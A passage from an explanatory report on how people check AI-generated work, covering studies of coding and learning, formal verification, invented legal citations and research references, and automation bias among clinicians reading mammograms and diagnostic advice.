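| Pattern of use | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or verify code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
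| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had the AI write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or asked about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The 12 who left the coding or debugging to the assistant averaged about 33%. The people with the lowest scores did a kind of checking, repeatedly asking the AI whether the code was right and how to fix it. Some participants in *Looks Fine to Me* similarly told the agent to check its own work. Programmers can spend a long time checking this way without forming a view of what might be wrong.

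However, the study randomized only whether participants had access to AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked how the library worked may have been more curious or more able from the start. The 86% is the average of two people. Participants took the quiz straight after the tasks, so it doesn't show how much they would remember a month later. The study is good evidence that access to AI reduced how much people learned, but weaker evidence that asking more questions would have prevented this.

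### From reading code to judging specifications

People don't have to read every line of code if a machine can check it. Tests do some of this checking, but they usually cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs. A program that takes eight bytes of input has about 18 billion billion possible inputs, and a computer trying a billion per second would need almost 600 years to test them all. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, the tests may also repeat its mistakes. For example, if the agent wrongly assumes that refunds don't affect a total, it may write a test with the same assumption, and the faulty code will pass.

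Formal verification covers every input at once. It requires a precise statement of what the program must do, called a specification, and a mathematical proof that the code meets it. A proof checker, a fairly small program, then confirms that each step of the proof follows. In *Prediction* (2025), the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann argues that this suits LLMs well because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. He says he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

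Until recently, such proofs took experts years. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which run a program on random inputs to see whether it crashes. For 239 of these tests, Claude replaced the random sampling with a proof. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that on any input under 64 megabytes, the test program will exit normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code).

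The proofs come to about 180 million lines, according to the Russian technology site OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Reading them at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 17 years, but nobody has to because the proof checker checks them. Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

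People still have to judge whether the specification is the right one. In this project that was fairly easy, since nobody wants a program to crash and the libraries' fuzz tests already existed. But a billing program can ignore refunds without crashing, so it could pass this kind of proof despite the error. The guarantees also depend on a model of the computer, in this case a RISC-V processor running Linux, so they don't automatically apply to versions of the libraries for other processors.

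A proof can establish more when the specification covers more. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression method, follows its published standard. Most business software has no such standard, so someone would have to write down every rule about refunds, cancellations and late fees. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, specifications and models become the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification services, but their argument doesn't depend on that interest. Keles (2026), who is optimistic about formal verification, warns in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that formally verified systems can still have bugs and that people use the term "formally verified" for very different guarantees.

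A person may have to do this work only once. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project to translate proofs from one formal language into another. People defined how to generate specifications for the whole job and machines then verified each translation, so the amount of human oversight stayed the same however many translations there were. But a mistake in the shared definition could affect every translation, so the definition deserves far more scrutiny than any single piece of code.

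Programmers may not be good at checking AI-written code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an AI-written assertion, a small specification of what the result must look like. Participants judged 74% of the correct assertions rightly (a false alarm rate of 26%) but only 49% of the incorrect ones (the catch rate), and were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5. These rates give a $d'$ of about 0.62, compared with 1.68 for Reviewer A in the earlier example.

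The paper gives an example of an assertion that looks right but is wrong. A function should report whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than some threshold. The AI's assertion checks that if the function answers yes, the list contains two unequal numbers that are close enough. It checks nothing when the answer is no, so a function that always answered no would pass. It also ignores pairs of equal numbers, so it would reject the correct answer of yes for the list 5, 5.

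Plain-English explanations did not help participants overall. Poor explanations made participants' judgements less accurate than good ones did, and made participants more confident than they were with no explanation. In follow-up sessions, ten programmers talked through their reasoning and often compared the assertion with the function's description phrase by phrase. A faulty assertion can pass that comparison if it contains the right phrases, but testing it on the list 5, 5 would immediately reveal one of its faults.

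## What happens in law, research and office work, where errors surface late?

Code that divides by zero produces an error message, but nothing warns a lawyer who cites a court case that doesn't exist. An invented citation includes two parties, a court, a year and a page number, as a real one does. Invented references in research papers and consultants' reports are just as hard to spot by reading alone.

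A lawyer can usually check an AI-generated citation in a minute or two by looking up the case. But a brief may cite dozens of cases, skipping the lookups has no immediate consequences, and much of the eventual harm from an error falls on opponents, judges and clients. The lawyer therefore has less reason to check than the full harm would justify.

### How an invented case reaches a court

Court records rarely show who checked what, but in the patent case *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas (2026) made five lawyers explain themselves under penalty of perjury. Their client, Lexos, had sued the retailer Overstock over technology that changes the look of a cursor on a website. Lexos's technical expert had left out half of the agreed definition of "cursor image", and Overstock asked the court to exclude his testimony. Lexos's lawyers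 needed cases in which courts had let an expert testify despite such an omission.

The lawyer who drafted the response had practised for more than thirty years. He wrote a first draft in June 2025 and asked ChatGPT for case law to support it. For the second draft, he asked ChatGPT to write, as a judge, an order rejecting Overstock's request. He did not look up any of the cases it gave him. He later said he had meant to, but either thought he had already done it or was too distracted by a family medical emergency. Because he had asked for cases that favoured his client, the results fitted his argument well, which gave him little reason to doubt them.

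Four other lawyers signed the filings. US federal rules treat a signature as a promise that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry into the law, a duty the lawyer cannot delegate.

| Lawyer | What he did before signing | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafter | Used ChatGPT twice and checked none of the cases | $5,000 |
| Associate at another firm | Added exhibit numbers and suggested small corrections | None |
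| Local lawyer who filed the briefs | Read them in full on the day they were due but checked no citations | $1,000 |
| Lead lawyer | Did not read them | $3,000 |
| Senior lawyer | Did not read them | $3,000 |

The court publicly admonished all five and barred the drafter from continuing in the case. It spared the associate a fine because his superiors had not expected him to review the law. The lead lawyer's firm prohibited AI tools, but the drafter worked elsewhere, so the ban did not stop him. The court ordered the lead lawyer to set up procedures to ensure that citations are accurate.

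The local lawyer did read the briefs, but he said none of the citations drew his attention. Earlier in the case, he had noticed an incomplete citation in a draft, found the original and corrected it. That error was visible on the page, but ChatGPT's citations looked complete. He was checking as some people in surveys say they do, looking something up only when it seems suspicious.

Some errors in the brief were much harder to find than others. One case it cited, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, did not exist, and a lookup would have shown this. Another, *Liquid Dynamics v. Vaughan*, was real, but the quotation from it was not, which a lawyer could have discovered by searching the opinion for the quoted words. The brief also cited *Liquid Dynamics* as support for admitting an expert who had used a partly incorrect definition. The appeals court had actually approved the exclusion of expert testimony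 that relied on an incorrect definition, but a lawyer would have had to read the opinion and think about it to discover that.

Hicks (2026) makes a similar distinction in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, written for the Free Law Project, a non-profit that runs a free database of court opinions. A free lookup tool catches invented cases, but only careful reading reveals that a real case doesn't support the point it is cited for. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a decision requires a citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated each case. Only a lawyer who knows the client will notice that a brief has given up a strong argument. The analytical effort ranges from almost none for the lookup to a great deal for noticing the abandoned argument.

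A lawyer who makes only the easy checks can therefore remove the obvious signs of an error and leave the error itself. In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, a Delaware dispute described in an order by Vice Chancellor Will (2026), opponents pointed out invented quotations in a brief. The next day, the lawyer who had signed it filed a corrected version that dropped the quotation marks but kept the false statements of law. For example, it still cited a case about using company money for personal benefit as support for a principle about the financial interests of people who run companies. Checking that the case existed would not have exposed this error, because the case is real.

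The lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and had left the citation checks to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*. The court fined him $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500*.

### Why the number of caught errors gives no rate

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, maintains the best-known list of such cases. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Hicks notes that most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

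The legal software company Clio, in *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, used a shorter, earlier version of Charlotin's list, *AI Hallucination Cases*, to calculate a rate of one documented hallucination per 41,000 US cases. Clio warns that the count includes only errors that someone caught. The count is narrower still because Charlotin generally lists a case only if a court has found or implied that someone relied on invented material. The denominator is also a problem because it includes cases in which nobody used AI.

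The recorded number is the product of the number of filings with invented material, the share of those that someone notices, and the share of the noticed ones that a court writes about. The same increase of 400 cases in three months could come from 1,000 faulty filings, if people noticed half and courts wrote about 80% of those, or from 4,000, if people noticed a fifth and courts wrote about half of those.

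Some errors get past opposing lawyers. Barago (2026), in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street*, describes a California appeal in which the opposing lawyers seem to have learned of the invented quotations only when the court raised them. In a federal appeal, the judges criticised the opposing lawyers too, though less severely, for failing to spot invented quotations. An invented case that both the opposing lawyers and the judge miss never gets onto the list.

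The same problem makes the recent fall in cases hard to interpret. Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first part of the fourth. He largely credits better AI tools, and he may be right. But *Who Checks the Citations?* (2026), which proposes a test for citation-checking software, reports that fabrication rates had not fallen consistently from one GPT model to the next. The errors may also have become harder to notice. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) cites a federal appeals court's observation in February that the errors are now often false quotations or false statements of law. If fewer people notice such errors, the count will fall even if the number of faulty briefs does not.

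To estimate a real rate, researchers would have to draw a random sample of filings and check every citation, whether or not it looked suspicious.

### The checking moves to the recipient

When a lawyer skips a check, someone else may have to do it, usually with more effort. In the Kansas case, Overstock's lawyers compiled a table of the false and misleading citations, and the judge then went through them herself. The case number given for *Hockett* belonged to a Social Security appeal that she had handled. She searched her court's records and found no plaintiff called Hockett suing the city. She also found no such case from any other federal court in a commercial database. Showing that a case doesn't exist can take several failed searches, instead of the one successful search needed to find a real case.

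Courts have begun to make lawyers who submit invented citations cover some of their opponents' legal fees. Barago reports that an Oregon appeals court ordered lawyers to pay just over $8,000 towards the fees their opponents incurred in dealing with such citations. But opponents who miss the errors may get nothing, as in the California appeal, where the $10,000 penalty went to the court. This gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations as well as their own. The extra checking makes the system safer, but two sets of lawyers now spend time on a check the first could have done more easily, because the drafter knows which citations came from an AI.

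### Invented references in research

An error rate is easier to measure in research papers, because anyone can collect all the papers from a conference and check their references. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers (about 1%) accepted by NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained invented references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference, EMNLP 2025. Both counts are minimums, because they can miss references that are wrong in less obvious ways.

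Larger audits suggest that the problem extends well beyond computer science. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) covers 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four research archives and gives a conservative estimate of 146,932 invented references in 2025.

A quick check can miss an invented reference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, gives an example in which the title and conference were real but every listed author was wrong, so a search for the title would have found it. In medicine, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) describes invented titles attached to identifiers that lead to unrelated papers. Testing only whether the link worked would have missed the error. In one paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were invented.

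Many reviewers and authors don't check references carefully. In a survey reported in *GhostCite* (2026), 23 of 30 reviewers said they don't check references thoroughly, and 24 said they had never suspected a fake one. Of 94 authors, 39 said they copy and paste formatted references without checking them, and 13 of 75 said they cite papers that an AI suggested without reading them. The group of reviewers is small, and the true figures could be higher because people may be reluctant to admit such habits.

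The reviewers' behaviour is easy to understand. The 53 NeurIPS papers contained about 100 invented references between them. If the average accepted paper had 50 references, a reviewer would have to look up about 2,600 to find one that was invented. At a minute each, that would take 44 hours of dull work and leave less time to examine the papers' arguments. It makes more sense to have software look up every reference and give people only the doubtful ones, which still need careful review. The audit of computing education started with 464 suspicious references and, after a deliberately cautious manual review, classified 30 as invented.

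### When writing is free and reading is costly

References are a small part of what a reader might check. Kuhle (2026), in *AI-Augmented Research*, uses a theoretical model to ask what happens to the rest when AI makes papers almost free to write while checking them still takes time. Readers can ignore a paper, trust it or check it. They know each author's reputation, $\rho$, which is the probability that a paper by that author is correct. Using a correct result is worth $V$, using a wrong one does damage $D$, and checking costs $c_v$. The three choices are worth, on average,

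$$\text{ignore: } 0 \qquad \text{trust: } \rho V - (1-\rho)D \qquad \text{check: } \rho V - c_v$$

Checking is better than ignoring when the author is right often enough to justify the effort, and better than trusting when the author is wrong often enough to be dangerous. Readers therefore check a paper only when

$$\frac{c_v}{V} \le \rho < 1 - \frac{c_v}{D}$$

Suppose a correct result is worth 1 unit, a wrong one does 2 units of damage, and checking takes effort equivalent to 0.2 units. Readers then check authors who are right between 20% and 90% of the time. If checking takes 0.5 units of effort, they check only authors who are right between 50% and 75% of the time. At two-thirds of a unit, they check nobody, trusting every author who is right more than about 67% of the time and ignoring the others.

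When writing takes less effort, people produce more papers, and each hour spent checking one means neglecting more of the others because readers have a fixed amount of attention. Suppose a field has 10,000 hours a year for checking, and each paper takes ten hours. Its members can check 1,000 papers, which is half of the literature if authors write 2,000 papers and 1% if they write 100,000. As the number of papers grows without limit, the share that anyone checks falls toward zero, and people decide whether to use a paper only by its author's reputation.

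An experiment that Kuhle cites suggests that reviewers already rely on authors' reputations. When a paper listed only its Nobel-winning co-author, 23% of reviewers recommended rejecting it, compared with 48% when the paper was anonymous and 65% when it listed only the junior co-author.

In the model, reputations are accurate, which may be too optimistic. A respected author who starts to use AI carelessly will keep a good reputation for some time because readers have stopped checking. The Kansas lawyers made this mistake on a small scale when they relied on a colleague with thirty years' experience.

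Kuhle also considers readers who escape the flood by asking an AI to summarise the literature. He assumes that the summary reports the majority view, that careful papers are right with probability $q$, and that papers which simply repeat the same AI's answer are all right or all wrong together. When the AI is wrong, the correct papers are a majority only if the share of papers that repeat its answer is below

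$$1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

If careful papers are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. Above that, everyone who asks gets a summary that repeats the AI's mistake. The limit is lower if an AI also reviews the papers and tends to reject those that disagree with it, because when the AI is wrong, those are the papers that could correct it.

The model's result reverses if AI reduces the time needed to check a paper faster than it reduces the effort of writing one. Readers then check established authors' work again and start to read unknown authors.

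### Mathematics and the purpose of a proof

This reversal looks most achievable in mathematics. A proof checker can confirm a mathematical proof, as it does a proof about software, with almost no human attention. It makes no difference whether the proof came from a famous professor, an unknown student or an AI. People still have to check the formal statement, as they do with software specifications, but for a well-known conjecture that is usually far less work than reading the proof.

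In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, declared that the goal of mathematics is understanding. A mathematician who works through a proof line by line may learn why the theorem is true and find a method she can use elsewhere. If she only sees that a proof checker accepted the proof, she learns only that the theorem is true. Similarly, the programmers who could use AI learned less about a new library.

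There is still a strong case for relying on checked proofs. Human reviewers miss mistakes, especially in long proofs, and many people who use a theorem need only to know that it holds. An engineer who relies on a result about error-correcting codes gains little from repeating the proof. Mathematicians can also study a proof after a machine has checked it, without risking months on an argument that turns out to be wrong. It is unclear whether people will still read proofs to understand them once they no longer need to read them for errors.

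### Consultancy, accounting and work passed to colleagues

Business reports have no equivalent of a proof checker and often no opponent looking for mistakes. In 2025, Deloitte Australia gave the Australian government a report on the welfare system that cost about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A legal academic at the University of Sydney noticed the errors after publication, partly because the report credited a colleague of his with a book she had never written. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of an AI model, and refunded part of the fee. The errors came to light because the report was public and happened to reach a reader who knew the field, but most consultants' reports are private.

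Accounting has stricter rules. International auditing standards require auditors to consider whether information is reliable enough to use as evidence, and to document their work so that an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit could follow it. A senior partner remains responsible for the result but, as in law, a signature proves only that someone has accepted responsibility.

Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure meant to make accountants analyse AI advice before signing off. The accountant records an estimate before seeing the AI's, compares the AI's claims with their sources, and writes down which advice she accepted or rejected and why. They haven't tested whether this improves accountants' judgement. They warn that compulsory checks can become a ritual, and that an accountant whose first estimate is wrong may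 cling to it. Some experiments have also found auditors too reluctant to take advice from AI, and extra checks could make that problem worse.

They also separate work that someone can check by tracing or recalculating from work that calls for judgement. Suppose a company might run out of money unless it gets a new loan. An AI can extract the date and amount from a signed loan agreement, and an accountant can confirm both in a minute. But if the AI says an email from the company's managers is credible evidence that a loan is coming, the accountant has no document to compare that answer with. Even checking a simple figure takes more than finding its source. In a test on three banks' annual reports, a search method placed the right page among its top three results for all 18 figures, but someone still had to confirm that the page contained the right number for the right year.

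Inside companies, unchecked work usually goes to a colleague. In a 2025 survey of 1,150 full-time US employees by the coaching company BetterUp and researchers at Stanford, 40% said that in the past month they had received AI-generated work that looked polished but lacked substance. They estimated that each instance took them almost two hours to deal with. The figures may be too high, because respondents were recalling annoying events and had to guess whether a colleague had used AI. But even a much smaller burden could cancel out the sender's savings. If a worker saves 30 minutes by sending an unchecked summary to five people, and each spends ten minutes working out what is wrong with it, the company loses 20 minutes overall, although the sender sees only the time saved.

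## How do clinicians check AI advice and AI-written notes?

A wrong diagnosis, like an invented reference, can go unnoticed for a long time. A radiologist who overlooks a small breast cancer may learn of it only when the woman finds a lump a year later, and may never learn whether software contributed to the mistake. Researchers therefore study checking mainly with test cases, where they know the right answer and can plant wrong advice. Most of this research concerns clinical decision support, which is software that gives clinicians advice, alerts, scores or suggested diagnoses for a specific patient. More recent studies cover notes and messages that LLMs draft for clinicians to sign.

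### Planted errors in medical images

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for describing breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists some reason to trust the rest, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

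| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Someone who copied every suggestion for the last 40 mammograms would have got 70% of them right. Based on the figures in the table, the very experienced radiologists got about 71% right and the inexperienced ones about 62%. They rejected almost a fifth of the correct suggestions, so they weren't deferring blindly, but they weren't good at telling which suggestions were wrong.

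The experiment had no unaided readings, so it doesn't show how many of the 12 mammograms the radiologists would have rated correctly without AI. A wrong rating is also not the same as a missed cancer. *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study, notes that a BI-RADS category isn't a diagnosis, though it affects what doctors do next. It also reports that radiologists read faster as the session went on, which could reflect practice or declining care.

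In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a likely cause of patients' acute respiratory failure, using case descriptions and chest X-rays. Participants were right 73.0% of the time without AI. Predictions from a standard AI model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, while predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points.

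Half of the participants also saw explanations, which highlighted the parts of the X-ray that the model had used. Some of these should have shown participants that the model was biased. For example, University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes highlights showing that the model was using low bone density, which is irrelevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy still fell by 9.1 points with explanations, compared with 11.3 without them, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

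Whether such a tool helps overall depends on how often it goes wrong in this way. If a share $f$ of its predictions were of the biased kind, the average change in accuracy without explanations would be

$$2.9\,(1-f) - 11.3\,f$$

This is positive only if $f$ is below about 20%. A hospital could exceed that limit without noticing if its patients differ from those in the model's training data, because the model would still help in most cases.

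### When experience protects and when it doesn't

Experience seems to help most when the AI's mistake is large. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents (doctors in specialist training) written reports of 15 fictional breast-imaging cases. Each report came with an AI estimate of cancer risk, which was wrong about half the time. Junior residents recommended the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was right and 45.3% when it was wrong. Senior residents did so in 90.7% and 89.3% of cases, respectively.

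The wrong estimates of cancer risk differed from the right ones by at least 33 percentage points, and the reports described the findings in words. A senior resident who read about a benign-looking lump and then saw a high risk estimate could see a clear conflict. The juniors were less likely to notice it. Their median confidence in the wrong estimates was 3 out of 5, compared with 1 for the seniors.

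Experienced radiologists can miss smaller AI mistakes. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment in which researchers changed 30% of an AI's recommendations by one category and showed them to six breast radiologists. Even with heatmaps showing what the AI had used, the two most experienced radiologists made a biased decision in about one in six of the altered cases. Six radiologists are too few to give a reliable rate, but the result is consistent with the drop among the very experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study.

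### A trial with doctors who had studied AI

Training in the weaknesses of AI might help where experience doesn't. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues report a trial of 44 doctors, conducted in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what LLMs can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

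The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult diagnostic recommendations from GPT-4o, along with any conventional references. Half could see the original recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. Three physicians who didn't know which group a doctor was in scored the answers for the range of diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps.

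| Outcome | Recommendations without errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

These figures average all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the unadjusted gap of 11.6 points means that the errors lowered scores by about 23 points in the cases that contained them. Using the AI was optional, and about 70% of doctors in both groups chose to use it, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

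But every doctor had access to AI advice, so the trial compares bad advice with good advice and has no group that worked without any. Some of the gap may exist because good advice helped, rather than because bad advice did harm. An earlier American trial suggests that the help could be small. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 doctors to use either GPT-4 and conventional references or conventional references alone. The median scores were 76% and 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But those doctors wrote their own prompts, while the doctors in Qazi's trial received finished recommendations, which may have been more useful.

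In a reply to the trial, Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu raise a different objection, that wrong information from a colleague would have done the same damage. If so, the trial shows that doctors are vulnerable to misleading information, but not that they defer more to AI than to a colleague. This is plausible, since doctors make similar mistakes without AI. *Bias Sensitivity in Diagnostic Decision-Making* identifies irrelevant but prominent case details as a major source of biased diagnosis. The objection applies equally to the experiments by Dratsch and Jabbour, since neither tested the same wrong advice under a colleague's name.

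To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary the source of the advice as well as its correctness. They could give doctors identical recommendations, right or wrong, and attribute them at random to an AI or to an experienced colleague. Suppose wrong advice lowered scores by 23 points compared with right advice when it seemed to come from an AI, and by 20 points when it seemed to come from a colleague. Only the 3-point difference would reflect the belief that the advice came from a machine. A further group that got no advice would show how much of each drop came from wrong advice lowering scores rather than right advice raising them. The trial would have to be large, because estimating the difference between the two drops as precisely as a single drop takes about four times as many people.

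Even that trial would not show whether doctors had stopped thinking, because a doctor can look up the suggested disease, weigh the symptoms and still accept a wrong suggestion. To distinguish that doctor from one who accepted it without checking, researchers would also need to record which references each doctor opened and what each considered before and after seeing the advice.

The right remedy depends on whether doctors defer to AI in particular or to any plausible suggestion. If they defer to AI in particular, it may help to teach them how LLMs fail or to change how the advice appears, as Qazi and colleagues later tried with a behavioural nudge. If any plausible suggestion misleads them, the hospital needs to improve how they test suggestions from every source.

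### Where radiologists look

Eye tracking measures effort more directly than accuracy does. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eyes of ten British breast-screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms first unaided and then with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The test set had 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the AI had missed.

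AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, which covers the full results published in July 2026, reports that readers found a median of 71% of these 14 cancers without AI and 39% with it. These misses are omission errors. The same readers had also examined cases without AI, so the drop can't be explained by weaker readers in one group.

Readers' eye movements changed only slightly. On the cancers that the AI had missed, they fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47 (about 6% less), and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56 (about 4% less). The share of cancers found fell by almost half. Readers may often have looked at roughly the same places but treated the absence of a mark as evidence that nothing was wrong. This seems more likely than the alternative, that looking slightly less was enough to make them miss a faint cancer.

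Another result fits that explanation. Of 14 healthy cases that the AI had wrongly marked, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI and 21% without it. In one of these cases, the AI marked three areas but scored them only 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who wanted further tests fell from six to two. Readers may have taken a low score as reassurance. With AI, they missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms, as would happen if they had a higher threshold for calling a woman back. But readers always did the unaided round first, so the order could also have affected the results.

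The median reading took 25 seconds when the AI had marked nothing and 34 seconds when it had marked four or more areas. Readers seem to have spent time examining the marks, so the AI did not simply make them read faster.

Gommers and colleagues found a similar shift in attention in a study of 12 radiologists and 150 women's mammograms, half of which showed cancer. According to RSNA's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*, the radiologists were more accurate with AI, and their reading time didn't discernibly change. They spent more time on areas that contained real lesions and, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, less on the rest of the breast. This is a good use of attention when the AI marks the right areas, but any cancer it misses will be in the part of the image that now gets less attention.

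Cancers made up a far larger share of cases in both studies than they do in ordinary screening. Two-thirds of the cases in the British test were cancers, while the vision researcher Jeremy Wolfe, in Diagnostic Imaging (2025), puts the share in North American screening at about 0.4%. Wolfe notes that removing half of the cases as obviously healthy would raise that share only to 0.8%. People tend to miss more targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), so catch rates could be lower in ordinary screening.

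### When clinicians rely on AI too little

In other experiments, clinicians underuse AI advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, gave professional radiologists AI predictions, background information about the patient, or both. The background information improved their performance, but on average the AI predictions did not. Agarwal and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to radiologists giving the AI's predictions too little weight and treating them as independent of what they had seen for themselves.

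The second mistake is double counting. Suppose a patient has a 10% chance of pneumonia before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist sees a shadow that triples the odds of pneumonia, which raises the chance to 25%. The AI then reports evidence of the same strength. If its evidence were independent, the chance would rise to 50%. But if the AI has detected the same shadow, the chance is still about 25%.

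In the American trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 working alone had a median score of 92%, while doctors who could use it scored 76%. Di Santi and Florida's index, which compares a pair with the better of its two members, gives (76 − 92)/92, or about −0.17. Doctors with GPT-4 took about as long per case as those without it (a median of 519 seconds, compared with 565, with a wide margin of error). Prompting may explain part of the gap in scores, because the researchers carefully developed the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the doctors wrote their own.

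Clinicians follow AI into obvious mistakes and also fail to benefit when it is right. Both can happen if they move part of the way towards whatever the AI says. Suppose a radiologist always moves a quarter of the way from her own estimate to the AI's, and diagnoses pneumonia when she thinks it more than 50% likely. If she starts at 20% and the AI says 80%, she ends at 35% and still says no, even if the AI is right. If she starts at 45% and the AI again says 80%, she ends at about 54% and says yes, even if the AI is wrong. The same adjustment is too small to correct her when she is firmly mistaken, yet large enough to change her answer when she was narrowly right.

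Agarwal and colleagues conclude that unless radiologists can correct their mistakes, hospitals should usually give a case to either a person or the AI, rather than to a person assisted by AI. This would save the effort of checking, but only if the hospital can tell in advance which cases the AI handles well.

### Evidence from working hospitals

Studies with planted errors show what can go wrong, but not how often it does in practice. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. For two-thirds of the patients, a chatbot took a medical history before the appointment and sent the specialist a report with suggested diagnoses and tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. Consultations took 3.1 minutes when patients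 had used the chatbot unaided and 4.4 minutes when they had not used it.

To see whether doctors were copying the AI, Tao and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish notes written with its help from notes written without it. The classifier did little better than chance, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) of 0.57. They call this compelling evidence that doctors did not directly adopt the AI's content.

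Copying the chatbot's diagnosis would leave no trace in the notes if the doctor would have reached the same diagnosis anyway, and the two agreed in more than nine out of ten cases where the doctor had written something comparable. The trial also contained no planted errors, so it cannot show what a doctor would have done with a wrong suggestion after 15 seconds of reading. It does suggest that the chatbot had not changed the specialists' decisions in any obvious way.

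The strongest evidence that AI can help comes from MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI. The AI marked suspicious areas and sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Gommers and colleagues published the completed trial in January 2026, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) summarises its results.

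| Outcome | Screening with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%. The difference in cancers found between screenings could be due to chance, but the lack of a clear increase is reassuring, because radiologists who had relaxed too much would have missed more cancers that were then found later. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

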